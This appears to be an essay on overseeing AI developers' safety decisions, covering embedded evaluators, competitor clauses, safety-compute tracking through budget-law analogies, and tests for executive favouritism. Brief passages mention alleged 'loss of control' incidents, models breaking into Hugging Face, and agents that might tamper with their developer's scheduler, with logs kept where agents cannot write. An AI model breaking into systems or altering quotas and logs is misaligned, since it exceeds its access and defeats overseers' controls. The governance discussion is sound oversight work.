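Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, so they can learn of a problem before executives write a report about it. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information, such as details of compute and training, is too sensitive to publish. The evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions instead. The company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

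OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of run a veto would cover. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

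Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge to give them the same access as an employee.

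The restriction on employee discussions is serious because engineers often mention a worry to a colleague long before they write it down. It should not apply to private briefings for the board committee, whose members already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. Before each large decision, the committee could ask the evaluators whether they have seen anything that contradicts management's paper. The evaluators could answer within a day, since they would already know the models.

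### Direct access to safety staff

The company's own safety staff can answer even faster. In the India case, the directors learned more from one employee in a hallway than from six hours with the executives. Employees know which tests failed the first time and which results the final summary leaves out. But their managers decide their pay and promotion, so a director who asks them in front of those managers will learn little.

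Before each review, the committee could itself choose a few safety researchers and meet them privately. It should ask specific questions, such as what they would test with two more weeks. A researcher can answer that question without accusing anyone of hiding something.

These sources are most valuable when they don't all depend on the same evidence. If evaluators and safety staff each have an independent 40% chance of telling the committee what it needs to know, the committee has a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) of learning it. If both rely on the same test results from the flagship team, that chance may stay close to 40%. The committee should therefore prefer evaluators who run some of their own tests over those who only read the company's report.

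Directors should also receive a full list of incidents. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested the claim yet, but directors who knew only about the famous break-in could not have judged whether it was an exception.

### When a competitor moves first

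Even a well-informed committee may find that a competitor's actions have changed the standard. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to make such changes cautiously and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

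Anthropic changed its policy in a similar direction in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Under the more qualified July version, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

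Anthropic defends this approach by arguing that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research. The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company doesn't remove a competitor's model from the market. But a second dangerous model can add to the harm, particularly if it has different weaknesses or reaches different users.

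These clauses can also lower standards at several developers at once. If three developers each promise only to stay a little safer than their least careful competitor, one careless release lowers the standard all three have promised to meet, even if none of them has changed its opinion of the danger.

Both companies have asked for common rules that would reduce this pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that developers who take more precautions aren't at a competitive disadvantage. Until such rules exist, each company has to judge its competitors for itself, usually from public statements and incomplete tests.

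Executives who want to launch are badly placed to judge whether a competitor's model justifies relaxing a safeguard. They can always find a competitor that seems close behind, and directors have few ways to check. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk analysis at least gives the board and the trust a say when such a comparison plays a major role. A company without such a rule should treat every use of a competitor clause as a change to its safety framework, which needs the board's consent. The executives' proposal should name the competitor's model, the safeguard they want to relax and the evidence that the competitor lacks it. The board could also make the relaxation expire after 90 days unless executives show that the competitor's model is still available and poorly protected.

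## Tracking compute after approval

A board that has approved 5,000 chips for safety research still has to find out whether the researchers get to use them. Chips can arrive late, another project can borrow or take them, and they can sit idle while engineers repair a failed job.

Suppose the invented company's board approves the 5,000 chips for a 13-week quarter, and managers must report any transfer of more than 250 chips. At the start of each of the first ten weeks, a manager moves 200 chips from safety to the flagship project and never returns them. No single transfer is large enough to require a report, but together they take 2,000 chips, or 40% of safety's allocation. Another 1,000 chips arrive three weeks late, and a tenth of the remaining chip time is lost to idle chips and failed jobs.

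| Safety research, one quarter | Chip-hours, millions |
|---|---|
| Approved | 10.92 |
| Lost to late delivery | −0.50 |
| Lost to the ten transfers | −2.86 |
| Idle or failed | −0.76 |
| Used | 6.80 |

The safety team has used 62% of the compute the board approved. Transfers took only 26% of its chip-hours for the quarter, because most of them happened after the quarter had begun, but the team ends the quarter with 3,000 chips. If the next reversion point is whatever the team held on the last day, the loss becomes permanent. A director therefore needs to know both the chip-hours used and the chips held at the end of the quarter.

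The transfers are the most suspicious of these losses, but the others need an explanation too. Even when a late delivery is the supplier's fault, executives decide which project waits for its chips.

### How the US government releases approved money

The US federal government has dealt with this problem for more than a century. Congress passes an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit up to a set amount of money for a stated purpose by a deadline, often the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. The agency commits, or "obligates", the money by signing a contract or awarding a grant. After the deadline, the agency can't make new commitments with whatever is left.

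An agency can't use its whole appropriation at once. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, first apportions it, meaning that it releases the money in portions by period or activity. Congress introduced apportionment in the early 1900s because agencies were spending a year's money in a few months and then asking for more. Congress usually felt it had to pay to avoid shutting down a public service.

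A flagship project could put a board in the same position by using up its quarterly compute in eight weeks and then asking for more to finish a training run. If the company released the project's chip-hours in monthly portions, the board would learn of the problem while the project could still change its plans.

The Antideficiency Act, which contains the apportionment rules, forbids officials from committing more money than Congress has appropriated or OMB has apportioned. Agencies must report violations to the president and Congress. Knowing and wilful violations are crimes, although prosecutions are extremely rare.

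This protects against overspending, but a safety team is more likely to suffer from underspending. OMB can also use apportionment to keep an agency from spending money that Congress wanted it to spend.

### Moving money between purposes

An agency needs permission in law to transfer money from one appropriation account to another. It has more freedom to move money within an account, which officials call reprogramming, but spending laws often require it to notify congressional committees first. A common rule requires 15 days' notice of any shift above $500,000 or 10% of a programme, whichever is less. The Defense Department also has to add up its small shifts into or out of many programmes. If the invented company did the same, with a limit of a tenth of safety's allocation (500 chips), the third transfer of 200 chips would bring the total to 600 and exceed the limit.

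A total can stay the same while the split within it changes a lot. In a compute report, "research" could stay at 50,000 chips while safety lost most of its share. Similarly, the Department of Housing and Urban Development wanted to reserve $1.3 billion of a roughly $4 billion homelessness programme for temporary housing and support services, moving money away from permanent housing. The programme's total would not have shown this shift. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Housing Rules Risked Penalising Domestic Abuse Shelters* reports that a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the department had exceeded its authority, finding that its new criteria let it bypass reviews of how well existing projects had performed.

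### Separate rules for delay and cancellation

President Richard Nixon repeatedly refused to spend money on programmes he disliked, a practice known as impoundment. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which has one procedure for delaying spending and another for cancelling it.

A president who wants to delay spending must notify Congress and have a permitted reason, such as saving money through greater efficiency. Disliking the programme doesn't qualify, a former OMB adviser pointed out in Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress*. The delay can't continue into the next fiscal year.

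To cancel spending, the president sends Congress a request, called a rescission proposal, and may hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it. If Congress doesn't pass a law approving the cancellation, the president must release the money. Congress used this process in 2025 to cancel roughly $9 billion at President Trump's request.

A company could use the same distinction. An executive who wanted to withhold some of the safety team's chips for a week would have to state a reason and an end date. Taking them permanently would require the board's vote, and the chips would go back to the safety team if the board did nothing.

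### The hold on aid to Ukraine

For the 2019 fiscal year, Congress appropriated $250 million for Defense Department aid to Ukraine. On 19 June 2019, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) learned that the president had asked about the department's plans for the money (OMB, 2019). That summer OMB withheld the remaining funds, about $214 million according to Government Executive (2022).

OMB did this through apportionment, issuing nine schedules with footnotes that made the unspent money unavailable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the schedules in *Office of Management and Budget—Withholding of Ukraine Security Assistance* (2020) and concludes that OMB held the money for a policy reason and therefore broke the Impoundment Control Act.

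The finding came in January 2020, about four months after the administration had released the money. By then the fiscal year had ended with about $35 million uncommitted, and Congress had to extend the deadline so that Ukraine didn't lose that money.

The administration had also held up State Department military aid to Ukraine. GAO's *Office of Management and Budget—Application of the Impoundment Control Act* (2022) found no violation in that case, because OMB had made reasonable use of its discretion in running the programme. GAO thus reached different verdicts on two holds on aid to the same country because the reasons for them differed. A compute log can show that 2,000 safety chips sat idle for a week, but not whether an experiment was late or an executive had told the scheduling team to wait. The company should therefore also record the reason for each hold and the name of whoever ordered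 it.

Auditors also need access to the evidence. OMB (2021) denied that it owed GAO full disclosure, arguing that officials need to deliberate in private. In 2025 another agency didn't answer GAO's questions at all, so GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services—Applicability of the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) relied on sworn testimony, court cases and public spending data, and still found a violation. An evaluator at an AI developer would rarely have such alternatives, because outsiders can't see the company's compute records.

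Congress later required OMB to publish its apportionments. In March 2025, the Trump administration took down the website where OMB published them, and it restored the site that August after courts ordered it to.

### Cancelling money by waiting

On 28 August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The money would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days were over. The administration planned to hold the money until then, so that it would lapse even if Congress never voted. This is known as a pocket rescission. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that, because of the timing, the spending ends instead of resuming if Congress does nothing.

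The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) describes the legal dispute. OMB points out that the Act forbids delays that run into the next fiscal year but has no such ban on cancellation requests. GAO relies on the requirement that money "shall be made available for obligation" unless Congress cancels it, since expired money can't be made available. GAO's reading is more convincing because OMB's would let a president do alone what the Act requires Congress to approve. But Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* disagrees, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

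Groups that receive foreign aid had been in court since February 2025 over the administration's failure to spend the money. On the day of Trump's request, an appeals court ruled that the groups couldn't use a general law on government procedure to enforce the Impoundment Control Act, because Congress had given that job to the head of GAO. They went back to the trial court with a claim based on the spending law itself, and six days after the request they won an order to commit about $10.5 billion, including $4 billion that Trump wanted to cancel.

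The administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order as it applied to the $4 billion. The Department of State's *Reply in Support of Application for Partial Stay of the Injunction* (2025) described the dispute as part of a political process between the president and Congress. The Chief Justice paused that part of the order the day after the application arrived. The full Court provisionally granted the request on 26 September, four days before the deadline, and the money then expired. *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding* (Howe, 2025) reported Justice Elena Kagan's objection that the Court should have let the lower courts examine such an important question first.

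### The 2026 request and the housing groups

The administration left even less time a year later, when it announced on Friday 25 September 2026 that it was cancelling about $810 million in domestic spending, five days before the money expired. The House had already left until November. GAO again concluded that the administration couldn't hold the money past its expiry. OMB's director, Russell Vought, called GAO "hyper partisan", according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Two senators tried to reverse the cancellation through a procedure that any single senator can block, and another senator blocked it.

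Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the delay was itself an unreported impoundment, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1 billion* (2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' critical analysis, *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, argues that the administration had been withholding the money for months. If so, regular reports of how much each programme had committed could have alerted Congress in time to act.

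Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reports that several states, education grantees and housing groups sued. The housing groups filed on 29 September to save $56.1 million in grants for advice to homebuyers and people at risk of losing their homes. Late the next day, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline. Cobb was not yet ready to decide on the groups' wider request but didn't want them to lose the money in the meantime, according to Hood-Nuño's *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (2026). The government objected that courts can't override a deadline set by Congress, according to Miller's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*.

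The order preserved the money but did not prevent cuts to services. Public Radio East's *NC housing counseling programs face funding cuts in federal grant dispute* (2026) reports that at the end of November the judge had heard arguments but had not made a final ruling, and some agencies had already cut staff and opening hours because of the delays.

The head of GAO has the clearest right to sue over withheld money but could not have sued in time. He or she must notify Congress and then wait 25 days of congressional session before suing, and the 2026 request left five days. GAO has brought only one such case, in the 1970s, and the administration released the money before the court ruled.

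An AI developer could create the same trap by accident. Suppose an executive may hold the safety team's chips for 14 days while the board considers a request to take them, and unused chip-hours lapse at the end of the quarter. An executive who makes the request ten days before the quarter ends can deprive the team of 1.2 million chip-hours without a vote. A company could ban such requests in the last month of a quarter, much as a bill in Congress would make OMB release money at least 90 days before it expires. Because nobody can recover lost chip time, whereas a court can extend the deadline for spending money, the company should also let the safety officer freeze a disputed transfer at once.

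### Legal review before a decision takes effect

Chile's comptroller general, who is independent of the government, reviews many decrees and resolutions before they take effect, a step called *toma de razón*. The review covers a decision's legality but not its merits. The comptroller has 15 days, and can extend this by another 15 in serious cases.

If the comptroller rejects a decree, the president can insist on it with the signatures of all the ministers. The comptroller must then allow it and send the papers to the Chamber of Deputies. The president can't insist on spending beyond the constitutional limits, and must take disputes over a decree's constitutionality to the Constitutional Court.

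Reviewing everything would be too slow, so the comptroller exempts many less important decisions and can check them later. Municipal decisions don't need this review, and some urgent measures can take effect before it. Presidents have rarely insisted on a decree the comptroller refused since Chile returned to democracy in 1990. This could mean they respect the refusals, or that officials rewrite doubtful decrees before submitting them.

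Under a system like Chile's, OMB's footnotes on Ukraine aid might have needed an independent lawyer's approval before they blocked any money. But if an agency never awards a grant, it issues no decree, so the comptroller has nothing to review. An AI developer that checked only transfers of compute would have the same gap, since a manager could leave the safety team's chips idle or put its jobs at the back of the queue without transferring anything.

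### Quotas, logs and transfer limits

A developer can build some of these rules into its scheduling software, which decides which jobs run on which chips. The software can reject any job that would put a project over its compute quota, much as the Antideficiency Act bars federal agencies from spending more than their appropriations. It can also enforce the safety team's guaranteed minimum by clearing other teams' jobs from the chips they borrowed as soon as safety researchers submit a job.

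Google's scheduling system, Borg, rejected jobs from users without enough quota and recorded what each job used in a read-only database, according to a 2015 paper by the company's engineers. In 2021 OpenAI's engineers described software that assigned machines to research teams and let lower-priority jobs borrow spare capacity. Both accounts are old, and neither explains who could change a team's share.

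Who can change the quotas matters most for a veto, because an executive who can edit them could take chips from safety without breaking a quota. Two people should have to authorise any change that takes chips from safety, one from the team that runs the chips and one from the safety officer's staff, because two people who both work for the flagship's sponsor would add little protection. If hardware fails at night, one person could make an emergency change that expires after 24 hours. In 2025 Anthropic described a similar two-person rule for access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but didn't extend it to moving chips.

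| Device | Closest public counterpart | Evidence at developers |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas by team | Apportionment and the Antideficiency Act | Described by Google and OpenAI |
| Logs of use | Records of money committed and spent | Described by Google; no published totals for safety |
| Limit on total transfers | Reprogramming rules | Proposal |
| Two-person authorisation | Chile's review before a decree takes effect | Described by Anthropic for model weights; a proposal for chips |
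| Usage reports sent straight to the board | GAO's reports to Congress | Proposal |

"Proposal" here means no large developer appears to have published such a rule for compute. Some may have an internal one, and a director can ask to see it.

The usage report should come directly from the logs each week and go to the board's safety committee and the chief executive at the same time. For each project, it would list the chip-hours approved, delivered, borrowed, idle and used. Executives could add an explanation but not change the numbers. The committee could let embedded evaluators, who already see confidential details of compute at Anthropic, check the report against the raw logs.

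The evaluators can start by checking that use, idle time and repairs add up to the total chip-hours available, which is 16.8 million a week for the invented company's 100,000 chips. If 5% is missing, the gap is 840,000 chip-hours, as much as the whole allocation for safety. The evaluators could also run a few small jobs of their own and check that each appears in the log under the right project.

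### Jobs started by AI agents

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, start a growing share of the computing jobs at AI developers. An agent can write an experiment, run it, read the result and start another within minutes. Developers don't appear to publish what share of their jobs agents start.

Suppose people at the invented company start 300 jobs a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. The reviews take ten hours a day, which two people can manage. If agents start another 30,000 jobs a day, the reviews take an extra 1,000 hours, which would require 125 more people working eight-hour days. The company would have to hire them, stop most of its agents or let reviewers approve jobs without reading them.

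It could instead approve a budget for each agent. A researcher might give an agent 500 chip-hours for a stated purpose, and the software would stop the agent's jobs once they had used those hours. Any new agents that the first agent starts must draw on the same 500. If each of 20 new agents received its own 500, one approval could lead to 10,500 chip-hours of use.

Transfer limits also have to apply to the combined borrowing of all of a project's agents. If 100 agents working for the flagship project each borrow 20 idle safety chips, they take 2,000 chips, the same loss as the manager's ten transfers. This could happen in an afternoon without anyone intending it. The log should record each agent's project and the person responsible for the agent, and everything the agent borrows should count against that project's limit.

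Agents should not have permission to change quotas or logs. That may not be enough, since models that can break into Hugging Face might also break into their own developer's scheduler. If the logs were also copied to a separate system that neither the agents nor the project teams can write to, an evaluator could check whether the two versions still match.

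## Testing whether favoured projects still get their way

An evaluator can learn from accurate logs how many chips the flagship project used, but not whether it got them on its merits or because of its sponsor. A company can follow every rule about consent and still give the chief executive's projects whatever their teams ask for. AI developers don't appear to have published any data that would settle this. The best evidence comes from large companies that divide investment money among their divisions.

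### Personal ties and money for divisions

In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, Duchin and Sosyura (2011) looked for ties between chief executives and division managers at 224 large American companies from 2000 to 2008. They counted a tie if the two had degrees from the same university, had worked together at another firm, or belonged to the same nonprofit organisation, such as a charity or a golf club.

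A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's ties went with 8.5% more capital to invest, or about $5.3 million a year for a typical division. Duchin and Sosyura (2012) put the figure at 9.2% in a summary of the later version. For a project with 30,000 chips, an 8.5% increase would be 2,550 chips, about half of what safety research has in the invented company.

To test whether connected managers simply run better divisions, Duchin and Sosyura looked at divisions where the manager stayed but the chief executive changed. The division's investment rose when the manager had closer ties to the new chief executive than to the old one, and fell when the ties were weaker. The manager's ability presumably hadn't changed. But a new chief executive may also bring a new strategy that favours businesses both people know, so the test doesn't rule out every explanation other than favouritism.

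A manager's seat on the board, seniority, long service and high pay had no significant effect. An evaluator who looks for favourites only on the organisation chart may therefore miss them. Using data from 1996 to 2004, Gaspar and Massa (2011) also found in *The Role of Commonality between CEO and Divisional Managers* that divisions run by connected managers received more investment. Investment in those divisions depended less on their own cash shortfalls and more on cash from other divisions. If favoured projects were similarly protected during a chip shortage, the cuts would fall on projects whose managers lack such connections.

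Xuan (2009), in *Empire-Building or Bridge-Building?*, found that new chief executives gave significantly more money to divisions they had not worked in than to those they had risen through, which looks like the opposite result. The pattern was stronger when the chief executive had less authority or the other divisions had more bargaining power, which suggests that chief executives used the money to win those divisions' cooperation.

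The findings are compatible because Xuan studied chief executives' careers inside the firm, while Duchin and Sosyura studied personal ties, most of them formed outside it. At an AI developer, a list of projects that may be favoured should therefore include those of any research head whose support the chief executive needs.

### Cash windfalls inside one conglomerate

*Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) uses the internal accounts of a multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees to compare planned and actual investment at its twenty business units from 2002 to 2006. It also scores the units' 43 managers on power and connections, using measures such as length of service and how much background they shared with the chief executive.

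The yearly budget left little room for influence. Managers presented their plans on standard forms and negotiated them for months. The study found no statistical link between a manager's power and the planned budget.

More powerful managers increased investment more when headquarters received unexpected money. In six quarters, headquarters sold stakes in other companies, raising an average of €938 million a quarter. After a windfall of that size, a manager at the 75th percentile of one power index increased investment by 39%, compared with 2% for a manager at the 25th percentile.

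Managers had room to spend more because they had asked for too much. 83% of the time, units invested less than their budgets allowed, so a manager could point to an approved plan when the windfall came. Some managers also said approval became less strict in those periods. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), adds that powerful managers overinvested and that their units later performed worse.

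A delivery of new chips is the closest thing an AI developer has to a windfall. If 10,000 chips reach the invented company in the middle of a quarter, executives could assign them in a few days without the scrutiny that the quarterly plan received, so an evaluator should examine each delivery separately. The company could also let unused approvals lapse at the end of the quarter, so that a project can't use an old one to claim new chips.

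The study covers only one firm, and just 20 of the 43 managers answered the survey used for half of its measures of power. When the firm had a windfall, powerful managers captured more equipment spending but not more research and development spending. The research money went mainly to scientists and engineers, whom the firm could not hire at short notice. Researchers can use new chips almost at once, so compute is probably more like the firm's equipment spending than its research spending.

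### When a tie carries information

A chief executive who has worked with a project lead for years knows whether that person's forecasts tend to be too hopeful, and may rightly back an idea that nobody can yet prove. The same relationship can also make the chief executive overlook weak results.

Duchin and Sosyura tested which effect was stronger by checking whether firms invested more in divisions with better opportunities. They judged a division's opportunities by how highly the stock market valued similar companies relative to their assets. Closer ties were associated with investment that responded less to opportunities at firms with weak governance, but more at firms whose earnings outside analysts found hard to predict.

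The effects on company value were similar. Among the quarter of firms with the weakest governance, a one-standard-deviation increase in ties was associated with a 6.3% lower value relative to comparable single-business firms, while among the quarter that analysts found hardest to predict, it was associated with a 4.1% higher value. Some AI developers probably belong to both groups, because their founders control the votes and outsiders can't easily judge their research. We can't predict from the study which effect would be larger at those developers.

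Able managers may also deserve larger allocations. Benz, Demerjian and colleagues (2023) found that managers with higher measured ability received substantially larger allocations, particularly at better-governed firms, and that the extra money raised the firms' value.

Ties also matter after funds have been allocated. In *Protecting Your Friends*, Obermann and colleagues estimated that a tie to the chief executive made a division manager about 40% less likely to leave the firm apparently involuntarily. Poor results predicted such departures only for managers without a tie. The chief executives may have been protecting friends or may have worked better with people they knew. An evaluator at an AI developer could check whether disappointing results ever end a project that the chief executive sponsors.

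None of these studies observed a board refusing anything. Duchin and Sosyura's measure of governance combines shareholders' rights with the stakes held by managers and large institutions, so it is only an indirect sign of how closely directors supervise. Ties to directors were also associated with more capital, but the effect was 37% as large as for ties to the chief executive. The evidence from the conglomerate's budget supports formal review more directly, but executives reviewed that budget, not outside directors.

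### Veto holders have favourites too

McCarty (2000), in *Presidential Pork*, built a model in which legislators divide spending among districts and a president can veto the result. In the model, a stronger veto reduces this spending, but by less if the president favours some districts over others.

A simplified example without the bargaining in McCarty's model shows the problem. Suppose ten projects at the invented company each ask for 1,000 chips more than they need. An impartial officer refuses all ten requests. An officer who likes three of the projects refuses only the other seven requests, so the three favoured projects get 3,000 unneeded chips between them. This still cuts waste by 70%, so a report on total waste would look excellent. Project leads would soon learn to include something the officer wants.

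American presidents seem to favour some constituencies in distributing federal money. Since at least 1984, members of Congress from the president's party and those from closely contested districts have had an advantage in getting federal money for their districts. Congressional committee leaders have shown no systematic advantage. In *Presidential Particularism and Divide-the-Dollar Politics*, Kriner and Reeves (2015) studied federal spending by county from 1984 to 2008 and also concluded that presidents direct money to constituencies that are useful to them.

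Researchers disagree about what presidents gain by directing federal money to particular places. In *Presidents create political inequality by allocating federal dollars to electorally useful constituencies*, Kriner and Reeves say that swing states, loyal states and places that elect the president's allies in Congress get more. But districts with moderate members, whose votes a president may need most, don't appear to get extra money before important votes. Presidents may therefore be courting voters more than legislators.

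This spending also reflects much more than vetoes, since presidents propose budgets and run the agencies that award grants. It is good evidence that someone with power over a whole budget can have favourites, but weak evidence about the veto. An evaluator should test the safety officer's decisions for favouritism, just as they would the chief executive's.

### A test with 200 compute requests

Suppose the invented company's committee rules on 200 requests for compute in two years. The chief executive sponsored 40 of them, and the committee approved 36, or 90%. It approved 96 of the other 160, or 60%.

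The gap is 30 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1/40 + 0.6 × 0.4/160), or about 6 points. The plausible range for the true gap is roughly 18 to 42 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation. The range should be wider if many requests come from the same few projects, because those decisions aren't independent.

The gap still doesn't prove favouritism. The chief executive may sponsor better projects, or have staff who prepare better requests. Suppose reviewers who weren't told who sponsored each request had sorted all 200 into strong and weak before the committee saw them.

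| | Chief executive's requests approved | Other requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 34 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Weak | 2 of 4 | 62 of 124 |
| All | 36 of 40 | 96 of 160 |

The committee has approved requests of similar strength at the same rate, whoever made them. The chief executive's approval rate is higher only because a larger proportion of the chief executive's requests were strong. If the committee had approved all four of the chief executive's weak requests and half of the other weak requests, the evaluator would have some reason for suspicion, though four cases are too few to be conclusive.

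The evaluator should also compare the chips each project requested with the chips it received. A committee can approve everyone's requests at the same rate but give the chief executive the full amount and everyone else half.

### Comparing projects that barely won approval

Blind reviewers can't always judge research in advance, and at a small company they may recognise the flagship project even if the form omits identifying details. Later results offer another test. If the committee applies one standard, the chief executive's barely approved projects should turn out about as well as other people's barely approved projects. If they do worse, the committee probably set a lower bar for them. Economists use similar outcome tests to look for discrimination in lending.

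The test has to compare projects near the approval bar. Suppose a panel scores each approved project's results from 0 to 100, a year after approval.

| | Chief executive's projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly approved | 30 projects, average score 90 | 80 projects, average score 70 |
| Barely approved | 6 projects, average score 40 | 16 projects, average score 60 |
| All approved | 36 projects, average score 82 | 96 projects, average score 68 |

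The committee approved six of the chief executive's projects that did much worse than the weakest projects it accepted from anyone else. The chief executive's projects still did better on average, because they included excellent ones that would have been approved under any standard. Looking only at the averages in the last row could therefore lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that the committee had been too strict with the chief executive's projects.

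To use this test, the committee has to record how close each decision was, and do so before anyone knows the result. It could ask members to score each request, or mark the last few approved before the chips ran out. Each request should also include its own measure of success. The panel should account for any extra chips and staff a project received after approval, since a favoured project may succeed only because the company kept giving it more.

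With only six projects, a large gap in success rates could easily be chance. If two of the chief executive's six close cases succeeded and 11 of the other 16 did, the gap would be about 35 percentage points, with a standard error of about 22. With four times as many cases and the same success rates, the standard error would fall to about 11, but a developer may need several years to collect that many, and its projects may have changed completely by then.

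An evaluator with too few close cases could use Duchin and Sosyura's approach and track projects whose sponsor changes. If a project loses a third of its chips within three months of its sponsor's resignation, and no new results explain the cut, the sponsor was probably part of the reason the project had those chips.

### The same test for safety reviews

A favoured model may get an easier review instead of more chips. The evaluator can count the allowances reviewers made and compare them by sponsor. At the invented company, for example, the comparison could cover 32 reviewed models of similar ability and access.

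| | Chief executive's 8 models | Other 24 models |
|---|---|---|
| Median days of testing | 10 | 24 |
| Exceptions to the test plan | 12, or 1.5 per model | 12, or 0.5 per model |
| Conditions waived before the team met them | 5 of 20 | 4 of 60 |
| Thresholds loosened after test results | 2 | 0 |

The number of days spent testing is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the most likely to mislead, because a team with more testers or better tools may do in ten days what others do in 24. The evaluator should compare the tests staff completed with the tests they had planned, and find out who made any cuts to the plan.

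Even one case of executives loosening a threshold after seeing the results deserves attention. The evaluator can read both versions of the threshold and ask why the old one was wrong, without a statistical test. The committee should see every such change, including those that staff describe as technical corrections.

The company could also compare outcomes by running a random sample of the skipped tests after launch, rather than waiting for serious accidents, which are rare and may come too late. If the tests reveal serious problems in four of ten cases for the chief executive's models and one of ten for the others, reviewers have probably been granting the chief executive's teams exceptions on weaker grounds. The tests might also reveal a fault in time to fix it.

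### How the check can fail unnoticed

All these comparisons count only proposals that reached a reviewer. Suppose the chief executive drafted 60 compute requests and withdrew 20 after the safety officer warned privately that they would fail. The committee would still have approved 36 of the 40 it saw, but that is only 60% of the drafts. If nobody else withdrew anything, counting the withdrawn drafts would eliminate the gap between the chief executive's approval rate and everyone else's.

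Withdrawn and unfiled requests can also hide favouritism. Researchers who expect a refusal may never file, and those who do may have unusually strong projects. The company should keep dated drafts of requests, with the sponsor's name and the reason for any withdrawal, and the evaluator should ask researchers what they decided not to request.

Executives may also relabel favoured work as safety work. If ten of the chief executive's 36 approved requests had been filed under the safety team's name, the approval rates would have been 26 of 30 for the chief executive and 106 of 170 for everyone else. The measured gap would have shrunk from 30 percentage points to 24, even though the same people got the same chips. Whoever samples jobs to certify the safety reserve could catch this by checking who requested each job and who used its results. Executives can also keep a request out of the count by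 making it slightly smaller than the size that needs consent, as happened with some procurement contracts.

Refusals may be too rare for a refusal rate to be informative. Suppose a board reviews six launches a year and would refuse one in twenty on its merits. It has about a 40% chance of refusing none of the 18 launches in three years (0.95^18), so an evaluator can learn little from three years without a refusal. Even a board that would refuse 15% of launches has about a 5% chance of refusing none in that time. For launches, the evaluator learns more from reading each file than from calculating a refusal rate.

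### Reading a low number of vetoes

Vetoes, like British directions, can be rare because executives avoid proposing anything the veto holder would stop, or because the veto holder approves everything.

In the earlier example based on Romer and Rosenthal's model, the executive proposed giving safety 5% of compute when the reversion point was 5%, and 4% when the reversion point was 2%. The board approved both proposals, but its veto power protected 1,000 chips for safety in the first case and none in the second.

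Actual vetoes happen when executives misjudge the board, or when one side wants a public fight. More vetoes could therefore mean that the board has become stricter, that its preferences have become harder to predict, or that a new chief executive hasn't learned them yet. The two formal requests for delay that Kolter described in court are hard to interpret for the same reason.

To tell deterrence from weakness, the evaluator needs records of what happened before each decision.

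| Record | If the veto deters | If the veto holder is powerless |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts | Executives gave up chips or launch dates after an objection | Only the wording changed |
| Withdrawn proposals | The sponsor dropped the work | The work went ahead under another name |
| Dates of papers and launch plans | The committee saw the evidence before executives fixed a date | Customers had a date before the committee had the papers |
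| Questions from the committee | Staff supplied missing evidence before the vote | The committee approved without an answer |
| Compute logs | Jobs waited for consent | Jobs started before consent |

One row may mislead. For example, a committee might ask few questions because a good officer has already settled them. Several rows that point the same way are harder to explain away. The evaluator should also check the override records and ask the officer and a few project leads, separately, which plan they last changed because they expected a refusal. If the veto deters anyone, the project leads should be able to name such a plan.

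A company that introduces a veto can collect better evidence by saving the proposals from the year before. If the flagship team's requests for chips allocated to the safety team fall from 12 a year to three once the officer can refuse them, the veto has probably had an effect, even if the officer never uses it. The evaluator would have to rule out other causes, such as a large delivery of new chips that ended the shortage.

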